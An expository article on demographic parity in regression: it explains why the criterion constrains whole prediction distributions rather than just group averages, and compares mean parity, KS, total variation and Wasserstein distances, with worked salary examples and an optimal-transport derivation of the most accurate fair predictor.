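# Demographic parity in regression: why it constrains whole distributions and what it costs in accuracy

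## Regression, squared error and the definition of demographic parity

Demographic parity is a fairness criterion that requires a model's predictions to have the same distribution in every social group, so that knowing a person's prediction gives no information about their group. Most research on the criterion concerns yes-or-no decisions such as hiring or lending, where it requires equal acceptance rates across groups. It is much more demanding in regression, where the model predicts a number, because any range of predicted values must be as common in one group as in another. In *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints*, Charpentier, Denis and colleagues (2026) call parity natural in classification but often too restrictive in regression, where it can greatly reduce accuracy.

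### The most accurate guess

A regression model takes a person's record and returns a number, such as a salary, a first-year grade average or a risk of default. Here $X$ denotes the ordinary features in the record, such as education and experience, $S$ the sensitive attribute, such as sex or race, and $Y$ the outcome being predicted. A predictor $g$ is any rule that turns a record into a prediction $g(X,S)$. The usual measure of its quality is the mean squared error, the average of $(Y-g(X,S))^2$ over the population. Squaring makes one error of 10 count as much as a hundred errors of 1.

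Suppose three job applicants have identical records, and their salaries turn out to be 30, 36 and 42 thousand. The model cannot tell them apart, so all three get the same prediction. If that prediction is 36, the average salary, the squared errors are 36, 0 and 36, and their mean is 24. If it is 40, the squared errors are 100, 16 and 4, and their mean is 40. The difference between the two results, 16, is the square of the distance between 40 and 36. Shalizi (2015), in *Regression*, derives the general rule for a single guess $a$:

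$$\mathbb{E}(Y-a)^2=(\mathbb{E}(Y)-a)^2+\mathrm{Var}(Y).$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average, and the variance $\mathrm{Var}(Y)$ is the mean squared distance of the outcomes from their average. The guess affects only the first term, which is zero when the guess equals the average.

Applying the rule separately to each possible record gives the best unconstrained predictor:

$$f^*(x,s)=\mathbb{E}(Y\mid X=x,\,S=s),$$

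the average outcome among people with features $x$ in group $s$. Statisticians also call it the regression function or the Bayes predictor. Nothing in the derivation depends on a straight-line relationship, or on the features causing the outcome. Shalizi points out that the result holds just as well when one predicts causes from effects. It does depend on the choice of squared error (with absolute error, the median would take the place of the average). And $f^*$ is an ideal: a real model, trained on a finite sample, only approximates it.

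"Best" also has a narrow meaning here. In the salary example from *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (Chzhen, Denis and colleagues, 2020), $Y$ is the salary that the market currently pays, and the market may discriminate. The best predictor of that salary reproduces any discrimination in it, because accuracy is measured against what employers pay, which may differ from what they should pay.

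### Noise, and distance from the best predictor

The same arithmetic works for a whole population and for any predictor, good or bad. Kakade, in *Introduction and the Bias-Variance Tradeoff*, gives a short proof, which starts by splitting each error into two pieces:

$$Y-g=(Y-f^*)+(f^*-g).$$

Squaring produces the square of each piece plus a cross term, $2(Y-f^*)(f^*-g)$. Among people with the same record, $f^*-g$ is a constant, while $Y-f^*$ averages to zero because $f^*$ is their average outcome. The cross term therefore vanishes, and what remains is

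$$\mathbb{E}(Y-g)^2=\mathbb{E}\,(Y-f^*)^2+\mathbb{E}\,(f^*-g)^2 .$$

The first term on the right is irreducible noise, the spread of outcomes among people with the same record, like the 24 in the example of the three applicants. The second term is the mean squared distance between the predictor and $f^*$. The identity holds even if the noise is larger for some people or groups than for others. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (Wang, Zhang and Wong, 2026) observes that the noise adds the same amount to every predictor's error, so it does not affect which predictor is best.

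This identity is central to the theory of fair regression. It implies that the squared error added by a fairness constraint is exactly the mean squared distance between the constrained predictor and $f^*$. Chzhen and colleagues use it to restate the problem as finding the predictor closest to $f^*$ among all those that satisfy parity. The restated problem depends on the individual outcomes only through $f^*$.

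It also shows which corrections add a lot of error. Shifting everyone's prediction by 1 away from $f^*$ adds 1 to the mean squared error. Shifting the prediction by 10 for one person in ten, and leaving the rest at $f^*$, moves predictions by the same amount on average but adds 10.

### Describing a group's predictions

A group's distribution consists of the predictions that occur in the group and the share of people who receive each one. It does not depend on who receives which prediction or on the size of the group. For example, a group of five people with predicted salaries, in thousands, of 24, 28, 31, 40 and 52 has the same distribution as a group of ten in which each of these numbers occurs twice.

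Two functions describe a distribution completely. The cumulative distribution function, which most papers shorten to CDF, starts from a threshold and gives a share:

$$F_s(t)=\text{the share of group } s \text{ with a prediction of at most } t .$$

For the five people, $F(31)=0.6$ because three of the five predictions are 31 or lower. $F(35)$ is also 0.6, because nobody's prediction lies between 31 and 35. $F$ is 0 below 24, rises by 0.2 at each of the five predictions and stays at 1 from 52 upward.

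The quantile function runs the other way. It starts from a rank $u$ between 0 and 1 and gives the prediction at that rank:

$$Q_s(u)=\text{the smallest } t \text{ for which } F_s(t)\ge u .$$

| Prediction (thousands) | 24 | 28 | 31 | 40 | 52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the group at or below it | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

Reading down a column of the table gives the cumulative distribution function, and reading up gives the quantile function, so $Q(0.6)=31$ and $Q(0.8)=40$. When a rank falls between two columns, the quantile is the value in the column with the higher rank, so the median, $Q(0.5)$, is 31 and $Q(0.9)$ is 52.

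For a group of five people, the plot of rank against prediction is a staircase. In a large population where no single prediction is shared by a noticeable fraction of the group, the plot becomes a continuous curve, and the members' ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1. Theorists usually assume this continuity because it gives everyone a definite rank within their group. It also lets us compare the person at rank 0.9 in one group with the person at rank 0.9 in another, however far apart their predictions are.

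### The definition

A predictor $g$ satisfies demographic parity if, for every threshold $t$ and every pair of groups $s$ and $s'$,

$$\mathbb{P}(g(X,S)\le t\mid S=s)=\mathbb{P}(g(X,S)\le t\mid S=s').$$

Demographic parity means that, for every threshold, the share of predictions at or below it is the same in each group. In *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) express this by requiring the largest gap between the two groups' shares, over all thresholds, to be zero. This largest gap is called the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) distance.

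Two groups have the same distribution of predictions if they have the same share of predictions at or below every threshold. For example, the share above 30 and up to 40 is the share at or below 40 minus the share at or below 30, so groups that agree at every threshold also agree on every interval. *Fair Regression* (Agarwal, Dudík and Wu, 2019) uses this fact to reduce statistical independence, which formally concerns every measurable set of predictions, to a condition on thresholds alone. Predictions are therefore independent of $S$ exactly when the groups have the same cumulative distribution function, or equivalently the same quantile function. The quantile form, in which the tenth percentile, the median and every other quantile of the predictions are the same in each group, is often the most convenient.

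A second group has predictions of 24, 28, 36, 40 and 52, which differ from the first group's only in the middle value. With the threshold at 33, 60 percent of the first group and 40 percent of the second fall at or below it, so parity fails, and the KS distance is 0.2. With the threshold at 30 or 45, the shares match exactly, so an auditor who checked only those two thresholds would find nothing wrong.

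That matters because a regression model's user often picks the cut-off later, or never picks one. Agarwal and colleagues describe practitioners who resist tools that give a yes or no, because these limit their autonomy, and who prefer a score they can weigh themselves. A bank may lend above one score this year and a different one next year. In *Wasserstein Fair Classification*, Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues (2019) note that equal acceptance rates at one threshold do not imply equal rates at another. They call independence between the score and group membership "strong demographic parity". If a score has this property, any cut-off applied to everyone accepts the same share of each group. The guarantee covers only the score, so a loan officer who combines it with other information about the applicant can reintroduce the disparity.

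Demographic parity does not determine who gets which prediction within a group. Reassigning the first group's five predictions to its members in reverse order would preserve parity but reduce accuracy. A model that predicts the same number for everybody also satisfies parity, so the constraint can always be met, and the remaining question is how accurate a model that meets it can be.

The outcome $Y$ does not appear in the definition either, so an auditor can check parity from predictions and group labels alone, unlike criteria that compare errors. del Barrio, Gordaliza and Loubes (2020), in *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning*, contrast it with equality of odds, under which predictions must be independent of the group among people with the same true outcome. For yes-or-no decisions, this means that qualified people are accepted at the same rate in each group,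 and so are unqualified people. Suppose half of one group and 30 percent of the other are qualified, and a classifier accepts 80 percent of qualified and 20 percent of unqualified people in both. It meets equality of odds but not demographic parity, because it accepts 50 percent of the first group and 38 percent of the second. Whether that gap is a fault in the classifier or a fact about the applicants is a moral and empirical question, and the two criteria imply different answers.

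An aware predictor receives the sensitive attribute when it makes a prediction, and an unaware predictor does not. Divol and Gaucher (2024) explain in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework* that the attribute may be left out because the law prohibits its use or because it is unavailable.

### From classification to regression

The idea of demographic parity appeared in law before it appeared in machine learning. Del Barrio and colleagues trace an early form to the four-fifths rule of California's Fair Employment Practice Commission in 1971. Agarwal and colleagues cite the US federal version, under which the selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's rate.

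Divol and Gaucher trace the criterion in machine learning partly to a 2009 workshop paper, *Building classifiers with independency constraints*. The paper addresses training data that came from a biased decision process or from several sources with different labelling standards. A classifier trained on such data reproduces the data's unwanted dependence on a given binary attribute, so the paper proposes finding an accurate classifier whose predictions are independent of that attribute.

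Work on regression followed a few years later, at first with weaker constraints. Calders, Karim and colleagues (2013) presented their work as the first on linear regression under constraints of this kind. They constrained a model's mean outcomes or its residuals, the differences between outcomes and predictions. Agarwal and colleagues (2019) found that several earlier regression methods had controlled only a few summary quantities, such as the correlation between prediction and attribute. They instead required predictions to be fully independent of the attribute. For real-valued predictions, this imposes uncountably many constraints, one for each possible threshold, so they rounded predictions to a finite grid.

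### Why a yes-or-no output hides the problem

A binary classifier outputs 0 for no or 1 for yes. If a share $p$ of a group receives a 1, the group's average output is $p$, and the share of outputs at or below any threshold from 0 up to, but not including, 1 is $1-p$. The average therefore determines the whole distribution, so mean parity (equal average predictions) is equivalent to demographic parity. Similarly, *Distributionally Fair Stochastic Optimization using Wasserstein Distance* (2024) proposes a fairness measure that compares whole distributions, and proves that for 0/1 outputs it is equivalent to the difference in acceptance rates.

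Whether a task counts as regression here depends on the model's output rather than on the outcome it predicts. A borrower either repays or doesn't, but for a 0/1 outcome the average $f^*$ is a probability, as Kakade notes, so a bank that works with predicted probabilities of 0.35 or 0.82 is doing regression. *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (2022) separates a strong form of parity for continuous predictions, which requires equal distributions, from a weak form, which requires only equal averages. The strong form implies the weak one, but not the reverse. The two can differ once there are three possible output values. For example, predictions of 1 and 1 in one group and of 0 and 2 in another have the same average but no value in common.

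## What equal averages leave unequal

Suppose the best unconstrained predictor, $f^*$, predicts salaries, in thousands, for two groups of equal size. In group A the predictions follow a normal distribution with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. In group B the mean is 60 and the standard deviation is 15.

The simplest way to equalise the averages is to add 5 to every prediction in A and subtract 5 from every prediction in B. Both means are then 55, so the predictions satisfy mean parity, and the total wage bill stays the same. No other predictor with equal means is as close to $f^*$, because moving everyone in a group by 5 adds less squared error than moving some people by more and others by less, and any common mean other than 55 would also add more error.

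The shift moves the two bell curves but does not change their widths. In a normal distribution, the 16th and 84th percentiles lie about one standard deviation from the mean, and the 2nd and 98th lie about two.

| Rank within the group | A before | B before | A after | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd percentile | 40 | 30 | 45 | 25 |
| 16th percentile | 45 | 45 | 50 | 40 |
| Median | 50 | 60 | 55 | 55 |
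| 84th percentile | 55 | 75 | 60 | 70 |
| 98th percentile | 60 | 90 | 65 | 85 |

After the shift, 0.1 percent of A and 15.9 percent of B have predictions above 70. If each group had a thousand people, an employer who offered a senior grade to everyone above 70 would offer it to about one person from A and 159 from B. The same percentages of A and B have predictions below 40.

The shift also creates a gap at some percentiles and widens it at others. The 16th percentile was 45 in both groups before the shift, but afterward it is 50 in A and 40 in B. Because B was ahead on average, everyone in B loses 5, including people who were level with their counterparts in A or already behind them. At the 2nd percentile, B falls from 10 behind to 20 behind.

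For a person $z$ standard deviations above their group's mean, the gap between the groups before the shift is

$$(60+15z)-(50+5z)=10+10z .$$

The shift subtracts 10 from the gap at every rank, leaving $10z$. This narrows the gap for everyone above roughly the 31st percentile and widens it below. A uniform shift can make two distributions identical only if the original gap was the same at every rank, meaning the distributions had the same shape and differed only in position.

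Insurers face the same problem when they set premiums. *Mitigating Discrimination in Insurance with Wasserstein Barycenters* (Charpentier, Hu and Ratz, 2023) uses motor insurance data in which the chance of a claim is 8.94 percent for men, 8.20 percent for women and 8.67 percent overall. An insurer could equalise the averages by multiplying each group's premiums by its own constant, so that women pay nearly 6 percent more than the model predicts and men 3 percent less. The paper calls this too simplistic because it ignores the other differences between the two distributions. In the salary example, scaling both groups to a mean of 55 still leaves standard deviations of 5.5 and 13.75, with 0.3 percent of A and 13.8 percent of B above 70.

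### From zero covariance to equal distributions

Mean parity is one of several criteria that are weaker than demographic parity and easier to work with. Chzhen and Schreuder (2020), in *A minimax framework for quantifying risk-fairness trade-off in regression*, list papers that settle for zero correlation, equal means or equal higher moments. These criteria form a chain:

$$\text{demographic parity}\Rightarrow\text{equal moments up to order } k\Rightarrow\text{mean parity}\Rightarrow\text{zero covariance with } S$$

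Outside special cases, none of the arrows works in reverse.

Covariance, at the weak end of the chain, measures linear association, so it requires $S$ to be a number. If group $s$ makes up a share $p_s$ of the population and has an average prediction of $m_s$, and the overall average is $m$, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(g,S)=\sum_s p_s\,(s-\mathbb{E}S)\,(m_s-m).$$

Under mean parity every $m_s-m$ is zero, so the covariance is zero. With two groups, coded 0 and 1, the covariance reduces to $p_0p_1(m_1-m_0)$, so mean parity and zero covariance are equivalent.

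With three or more groups, zero covariance between the predictions and the group code does not guarantee equal averages. Suppose a company codes three equally large age bands as 1, 2 and 3, and their average predicted earnings are 50, 60 and 50. The covariance is zero because the youngest and oldest bands cancel out, yet the middle band is predicted to earn 10 more than the others. If the bands are renumbered so that the averages run 50, 50 and 60, the covariance becomes 3.3. A model can therefore pass or fail depending on an arbitrary choice of labels. Giving each group its own 0/1 indicator and requiring zero covariance with all of them solves this problem, because together these conditions imply mean parity. *Mean Parity Fair Regression in RKHS* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version of this equivalence for codings rich enough to tell the groups apart.

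Covariance is still used, for example in a procedure described in *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026). The procedure regresses the features on an estimate of the sensitive attribute and keeps only the residuals, which removes the linear association. The paper's theoretical analysis assumes that the affected features are normally distributed with the same spread in every group. The groups then differ only in their means, so subtracting the means removes every difference between them. In the salary example the spreads differ, so the same subtraction leaves A and B far apart.

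The $k$-th moment of a group's predictions is the average of $g^k$. The first moment is the mean, and the first two together determine the variance. Groups with identical distributions have identical moments when those moments are finite. Equal first moments do not imply equal second moments. The shifted salaries have the same mean in both groups, but their variance is 25 in A and 225 in B.

Matching the variances as well would produce full parity in this example only because a normal distribution is determined by its mean and variance. Other distributions can share both and still differ. Suppose half of one group has a prediction of 45 and the other half 65. In a second group, one person in eight has a prediction of 35, one in eight has 75, and everyone else has 55. Both groups have a mean of 55 and a variance of 100, and their third moments also match because both distributions are symmetric.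 Yet the groups have no predicted value in common, and an eighth of the second group passes a cut-off of 70 while nobody in the first does.

Matching any finite number of moments does not guarantee that two distributions are the same. *Retiring ΔDP* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) makes this point against the usual measure of demographic parity for predicted probabilities, which compares only the first moment, the mean. Because probabilities are bounded, two distributions of them are identical exactly when all of their infinitely many moments agree. Unbounded predictions can have different distributions even then. The textbook example is the log-normal distribution, a common model for incomes, which shares all of its moments with other distributions.

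### Equal rates at every threshold

If a decision-maker accepts everyone whose prediction is above a threshold $t$, the acceptance rate in group $s$ is $1-F_s(t)$. Demographic parity therefore holds exactly when all groups have the same acceptance rate at every $t$.

Groups that agree at every threshold also agree on every interval, because an interval's share is the difference between the shares at its two ends. Three more steps extend the agreement to all sets of predictions:

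- Shrinking an interval towards a single value shows that they have the same share at exactly that value. This covers rules that accept people at the cut-off as well as above it.
- Adding the shares of separate intervals extends the agreement to any combination of intervals.
- A standard theorem of measure theory, Dynkin's π-λ theorem, extends it from there to every measurable set, and that is the definition of independence.

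Demographic parity also guarantees equal shares when the decision rule is not a simple cut-off. For example, a bank might offer a special rate to applicants with scores between 40 and 45, or draw lots with odds that depend on the score.

The shifted salaries have equal rates only at 55, where half of each group lies above the cut-off. For predictions that vary continuously, no finite list of thresholds is enough, because a group's predictions can be rearranged between two neighbouring thresholds without affecting the rates at either. (Some methods deliberately enforce parity at a few chosen thresholds only, which is a weaker and cheaper goal.)

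The thresholds also explain exactly what mean parity misses. The difference between two groups' average predictions equals the difference between their acceptance rates, added up over all thresholds:

$$m_B-m_A=\int \big(F_A(t)-F_B(t)\big)\,dt .$$

Demographic parity requires the integrand to be zero at every $t$, while mean parity requires only that its positive and negative parts cancel. In the shifted salary example, B has the higher acceptance rate at every threshold above 55, and A does at every threshold below it. The area on each side is about 4.0, so the integral is zero.

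An example from Han and colleagues shows the same cancellation. Their model gives five people in one group probabilities of 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9, and gives all six people in another group 0.5, so both averages are 0.5. For thresholds from 0.4 up to 0.5, the model accepts one in five of the first group and everyone in the second, a gap of 0.8 over a range of 0.1. From 0.5 up to 0.9, it still accepts one in five of the first group but nobody in the second, a gap of 0.2 over a range of 0.4. Multiplying gap by range gives 0.08 in both cases, and the two cancel because the gaps have opposite signs.

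### The case for mean parity

Mean parity is nevertheless a sensible goal in some settings. Calders and colleagues used it in their 2013 work on linear regression. They also showed how to set aside the part of a gap that other attributes justify, using propensity modelling, which estimates how likely a person with given attributes is to belong to each group. Wei and colleagues adopt mean parity with unequal pay, employment and schooling in mind. When an employer reports its pay gap as a difference between average salaries, mean parity in its salary model closes that gap.

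Chzhen and Schreuder interpret a group's average prediction as the average amount of money allocated to salaries in that group. Under this interpretation, mean parity requires an employer to spend the same per head on each group. For an insurer, it requires each group to pay the same per policyholder. If the dispute is about how much money goes to each group as a whole, the spread within the groups does not matter. It does matter if the dispute is about who gets the senior posts or who falls below a minimum income.

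Whether equal averages are desirable depends on what the prediction is for. Hounzinhin, Ratnani and El Akri (2026), in *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It*, consider software that decides how much help to offer students. If two groups differ in what they know, a model that predicts the same average success for both is wrong, on average, about at least one of them. It overestimates the group that is behind, so a tutor that offers help to students with low predicted success would offer that group less help. When a prediction sets a salary, changing it changes what people receive, but changing a prediction in tutoring does not change what students know. The objection applies equally to demographic parity, which implies mean parity.

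Mean parity is also attractive mathematically, because the gap between two groups' average predictions is a linear function of the predictor. Any weighted average of two predictors with mean parity therefore has mean parity too. Averaging two predictors that satisfy demographic parity, however, can break it. Suppose groups A and B each have two people. One model predicts 50 for the first person and 60 for the second in both groups. Another makes the same predictions in A but swaps them in B. Both models satisfy demographic parity. Their simple average predicts 50 and 60 in A and 55 for both people in B, so the groups have the same mean but different distributions.

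Mean parity is easy to optimise for because it is a linear constraint. In a linear regression whose features leave out the sensitive attribute, the gap between two groups' average predictions is the dot product of the coefficients and the difference between the groups' average features. Mean parity is therefore one linear equation in the coefficients for two groups, and $k-1$ equations for $k$ groups. Minimising squared error subject to linear equations is a standard problem with an exact solution. Hounzinhin and colleagues show that mean parity between two groups is still a single linear condition when the predictor can be any function of the features.

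Wei and colleagues give a closed-form solution that also covers curved relationships. They work in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), a space of functions that can be very flexible but where regression can still be solved with linear algebra. Each record $(x,s)$ becomes a possibly infinite list of features $\phi(x,s)$, and a predictor is a weighted sum of these features. If $\Sigma$ is the average of $\phi\phi^\top$ and $h$ is the average of $\phi Y$, ordinary least squares gives the weights $\Sigma^{\dagger}h$, where $\dagger$ denotes a generalised inverse.

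Certain directions in the space of weights change the gaps between group averages. There are at most as many of these directions as there are groups, and Wei and colleagues construct a projection $P$ that removes them. The most accurate predictor with mean parity in this space is

$$g_{\mathrm{MP}}=P\,(P\Sigma P)^{\dagger}\,P\,h ,$$

which is least squares carried out in the directions that remain. Deleting the forbidden directions from the finished unconstrained fit would also produce mean parity, but usually with more error, because it does not refit the other weights.

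They then allow partial corrections. Let $g_0$ be the unconstrained fit, and suppose that a user wants each group's average to keep a fraction $\alpha$ of its original distance from the overall average. The best predictor is a simple blend, $g_\alpha=(1-\alpha)g_{\mathrm{MP}}+\alpha g_0$. If $L$ denotes mean squared error, then

$$L(g_\alpha)-L(g_0)=(1-\alpha)^2\,\big[L(g_{\mathrm{MP}})-L(g_0)\big].$$

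Closing half of the gap therefore adds only a quarter as much error as closing all of it. In the salary example, moving the means to 52.5 and 57.5 adds 6.25 to the mean squared error, while the full shift adds 25. Hounzinhin and colleagues find the same quadratic rule for predictors that do not use the sensitive attribute.

The blend also takes little computation. A user fits two regressions and can then calculate any compromise between them without refitting, whereas the penalty methods that Wei and colleagues compare against need a new fit for each one. The blending formula removed the mean gap completely on the training data but only approximately on new data. Its weakness is that kernel methods scale badly to large data sets, and Wei and colleagues used subsets of 2,000 people from two of their three real data sets.

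### Measuring the gap that remains

If equal averages are not enough, an auditor needs to measure how far apart the groups' whole distributions are. *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport* (2024) defines demographic disparity as a distance between these distributions and lets the choice of distance depend on the application. Four distances are common in fair regression, and the same model can look very different depending on which one is used.

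The **Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) distance** is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions at any single threshold, $\max_t|F_A(t)-F_B(t)|$. For two smooth distributions, it occurs where their density curves cross. After the mean shift, the curves cross at 47.1 and 62.9, each 7.9 from the common mean. The share above 62.9 is 5.8 percent for A and 30.0 percent for B, so the KS distance is about 0.24.

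**Total variation.** This is the largest gap between the groups' shares in any set of predictions, where the set need not consist of everything above a threshold. If the groups have densities $f_A$ and $f_B$, it equals

$$\mathrm{TV}=\tfrac12\int |f_A(t)-f_B(t)|\,dt .$$

Total variation is the largest gap between the shares of the two groups that fall in any one set of values. Those sets include the ones defined by thresholds, so total variation is never smaller than the KS distance. In the shifted example, the gap is largest for the range from 47.1 to 62.9, which contains 88.4 percent of A and 40.0 percent of B, so the total variation is about 0.48.

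**Wasserstein-1 distance (W1).** This is the average difference between people at equal ranks in the two groups:

$$W_1=\int_0^1 |Q_A(u)-Q_B(u)|\,du=\int |F_A(t)-F_B(t)|\,dt .$$

After the mean shift, the difference at $z$ standard deviations from the mean is $10z$. The average absolute value of $z$ in a normal distribution is $\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx 0.80$, so W1 is about 8.0 thousand. The two integrals measure the same area between the two curves, one by integrating over ranks and the other over thresholds. Jiang and colleagues use this to show that, for scores between 0 and 1, W1 equals the gap in acceptance rates averaged over all thresholds. Nearly all the shifted salaries lie between 5 and 105 thousand, so a cut-off drawn at random from that range gives an average gap of about 8 percentage points, compared with 24 at the worst threshold.

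**Wasserstein-2 distance (W2).** This is the root mean squared difference at equal ranks. *Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models under Demographic Parity Constraint* (2025) writes it as

$$W_2^2=\int_0^1 |Q_A(u)-Q_B(u)|^2\,du .$$

After the shift, the mean of $(10z)^2$ is 100, so W2 is its square root, 10. W2 is never smaller than W1 because squaring gives extra weight to large differences, which here are at the top and bottom of the scale.

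| Measure | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between means | 10 | 0 |
| KS distance | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Total variation | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| W1 | 11.7 | 8.0 |
| W2 | 14.1 | 10 |

All four distances are zero exactly when the distributions are identical, so any of them can test for demographic parity. But the shift reduces them by different amounts. The KS distance falls by half, the Wasserstein distances by somewhat less than a third, and total variation by only 15 percent.

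#### Units and small differences

KS distance and total variation are calculated from shares of people, so they do not depend on the units of the prediction. If the salaries are expressed in single units of currency instead of thousands, W2 goes from 10 to 10,000, while KS distance and total variation stay at 0.24 and 0.48. More importantly, KS distance and total variation would also stay the same if the employer halved everyone's distance from 55. That change would reduce the standard deviations to 2.5 and 7.5, halve every difference between people at equal ranks, and lower W1 and W2 to 4.0 and 5.

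Researchers disagree about whether a disparity measure should ignore the scale of the predictions. Chzhen and Schreuder think that if a predictor treats groups differently, multiplying all its predictions by a large constant should count as making the disparity worse. Their measure is built on squared W2 distances, so it grows with the square of the constant. Han and colleagues, by contrast, list invariance under invertible changes of scale among the criteria for a good fairness metric, and total variation satisfies it. The disagreement seems to come from the different uses of predictions they have in mind. Han and colleagues study probabilities that someone will compare with a cut-off, and rescaling the probabilities and the cut-off together changes no decisions. With salaries, premiums or prison sentences, the number itself affects people, so a gap of 10,000 is worse than a gap of 100.

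Three artificial cases show how far apart the distances can be:

| Predictions in the two groups | KS | Total variation | W1 | W2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at 55; everyone at 55.01 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 50, 52, … 68 in equal shares; 51, 53, … 69 in equal shares | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Everyone at 55; 99 percent at 55 and 1 percent at 1,055 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 10 | 100 |

In the top row, KS distance and total variation are at their maximum, although the difference would be too small to notice on a payslip. That can happen only because the predictions are so concentrated. Chzhen and Schreuder prove that a small Wasserstein-2 (W2) disparity forces a small KS disparity if the density of each group's predictions is bounded. The middle row shows why they consider total variation extremely sensitive to small changes. It reaches its maximum whenever the two groups share no values, however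 close those values are. In the bottom row, a tiny minority with enormous predictions hardly affects the measures based on shares but dominates W2.

Total variation's sensitivity also makes it awkward to estimate. Two random samples of salaries, recorded to the cent, rarely share many values, so the total variation between the raw samples is close to 1 even if the populations are identical. Han and colleagues therefore smooth each sample into a density curve before estimating total variation. They can compute W1 directly from the samples, and its estimation error shrinks faster than total variation's as the sample grows. Jiang and colleagues cite the same lack of overlap as a reason for choosing a Wasserstein distance.

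#### How the mean gap relates to W1

Wei and colleagues connect mean parity to these distances with an inequality. They define a model's mean disparity as the sum, over groups, of the distance between the group's average and the overall average. Its demographic parity disparity is the corresponding sum of W1 distances between each group's distribution and that of the whole population. They prove that

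$$\sum_s |m_s-m|\;\le\;\sum_s W_1(\text{group } s,\ \text{population}).$$

The proof uses the area between the curves. The left side adds up signed gaps in acceptance rates, which can cancel, so it is never larger than the right side, which adds up their absolute sizes. With two groups, whatever their sizes, the sums simplify to the gap between the two means and the W1 distance between the groups. In the salary example, the inequality is $10\le 11.7$ before the shift and $0\le 8.0$ after it.

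The two sides are equal when one group has the higher acceptance rate at every threshold, because no gaps in opposite directions cancel out. This may be common in uncorrected models. For a neural network that predicts income from US census data, Han and colleagues report a gap of 7.97 percentage points between men's and women's average predicted probabilities and a W1 distance of the same size, so the mean gap was an adequate summary of that model. It becomes a poor summary once developers train the model to reduce it, because they can do so by creating gaps in the opposite direction at other thresholds.

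Their results for a model that predicts employment show how much this can matter. One version of the network had no correction, another had a penalty for differences between the groups, and a third used adversarial training. In adversarial training, a second network is trained to predict a person's group from the first network's predictions, while the first is trained to prevent this.

| Employment model, women and men | Mean gap (points) | W1 (points) | Total variation | Accuracy |
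|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 6.7 | 7.1 | 0.21 | 81.8% |
| Penalty | 0.4 | 3.3 | 0.11 | 81.6% |
| Adversarial training | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.02 | 77.7% |

The penalised model is the fairest of the three by mean gap and loses almost no accuracy. But its W1 distance is more than three times the adversarial model's, and nearly half of the original disparity remains. The adversarial model comes much closer to demographic parity and loses about four points of accuracy. Han and colleagues conclude from comparisons like this one that earlier work underestimated the tension between fairness and accuracy.

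Wei and colleagues report more optimistic results. In their experiments, enforcing mean parity also greatly reduced the disparity between whole distributions, and their histograms of two groups' predictions look much alike afterwards. One of their two illustrations uses synthetic data in which the sensitive attribute only shifts the outcome up or down, so the groups' distributions have the same shape and equalizing the means makes them identical. The other applies a linear model to the Adult data set, which concerns incomes above $50,000. Using a neural network on the same data, Han and colleagues found that the penalty cut the mean gap between men and women by 95 percent but lowered total variation only from 0.49 to 0.40. The effect of mean parity on whole distributions evidently depends on the model as well as the data, so an auditor has to measure it.

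For regression with squared error, W2 has one further advantage, which Chzhen and Schreuder give as their main reason for using it. Its square has the same units as mean squared error, so fairness and accuracy can go on a single scale. For two normal distributions it also has a simple formula, which Charpentier and colleagues include in their insurance paper:

$$W_2^2=(\mu_B-\mu_A)^2+(\sigma_B-\sigma_A)^2 ,$$

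where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are each group's mean and standard deviation. Before any correction, the salary example has $W_2^2=10^2+10^2=200$. The mean shift removes the 100 that comes from the difference in means and leaves untouched the 100 that comes from the difference in spread.

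## The most accurate predictor with equal distributions

After the mean shift, the two salary distributions still have different widths. Demographic parity requires equal widths too, which an employer could achieve in many ways, such as giving A the distribution of B, giving B the distribution of A, or moving both to something in between. Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet (2020), in *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning*, worked out which choice keeps the predictions closest to $f^*$. Chzhen and colleagues independently reached the same result and published it shortly afterwards. The result is for aware predictors.

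### From people to distributions

The squared error that a predictor $g$ adds is the mean of $(f^*-g)^2$. Suppose $g$ satisfies parity, and let $\nu$ be the distribution of its predictions in every group. Within a group, $g$ replaces each person's $f^*$ with a new number, which moves the group's distribution of $f^*$ onto $\nu$. The mean of $(f^*-g)^2$ within the group is therefore at least the smallest mean squared distance needed to move one distribution onto the other.

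This gives a lower bound on the added error. The bound is attainable because, for any distribution $\nu$, an employer can move each group's predictions onto $\nu$ in the way that adds the least error, and the result satisfies parity since every group ends up with the same distribution. The problem therefore reduces to finding the best move onto a given $\nu$ and then finding the best $\nu$. The individual features matter only through $f^*$.

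Le Gouic and colleagues prove the lower bound for a wider class of fairness rules, covering any rule that depends only on the group distributions, such as a limit on how much the group averages may vary.

### Why the cheapest move keeps ranks

Suppose two members of A have predictions of 45 and 55, and the values available in the new distribution are 50 and 70. If the person with the lower prediction gets 50 and the other gets 70, the squared changes are 25 and 225, for a total of 250. If they swap values, the squared changes are 625 and 25, for a total of 650.

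The same comparison works for any two predictions $a\le b$ and any two new values $c\le d$:

$$\big[(a-d)^2+(b-c)^2\big]-\big[(a-c)^2+(b-d)^2\big]=2(b-a)(d-c)\ge 0 .$$

Whenever two people are out of order, swapping their new values lowers the total or leaves it unchanged. The cheapest move therefore gives the lowest new value to the person with the lowest prediction, the second lowest to the next person, and so on. A person at rank $u$ in the group gets the value at rank $u$ in the new distribution:

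$$y\;\longmapsto\; Q_\nu\big(F_s(y)\big).$$

The mean squared move then equals the mean squared difference between values at equal ranks in the two distributions, which is the squared W2 distance. For continuous distributions, this is a standard theorem of optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible.

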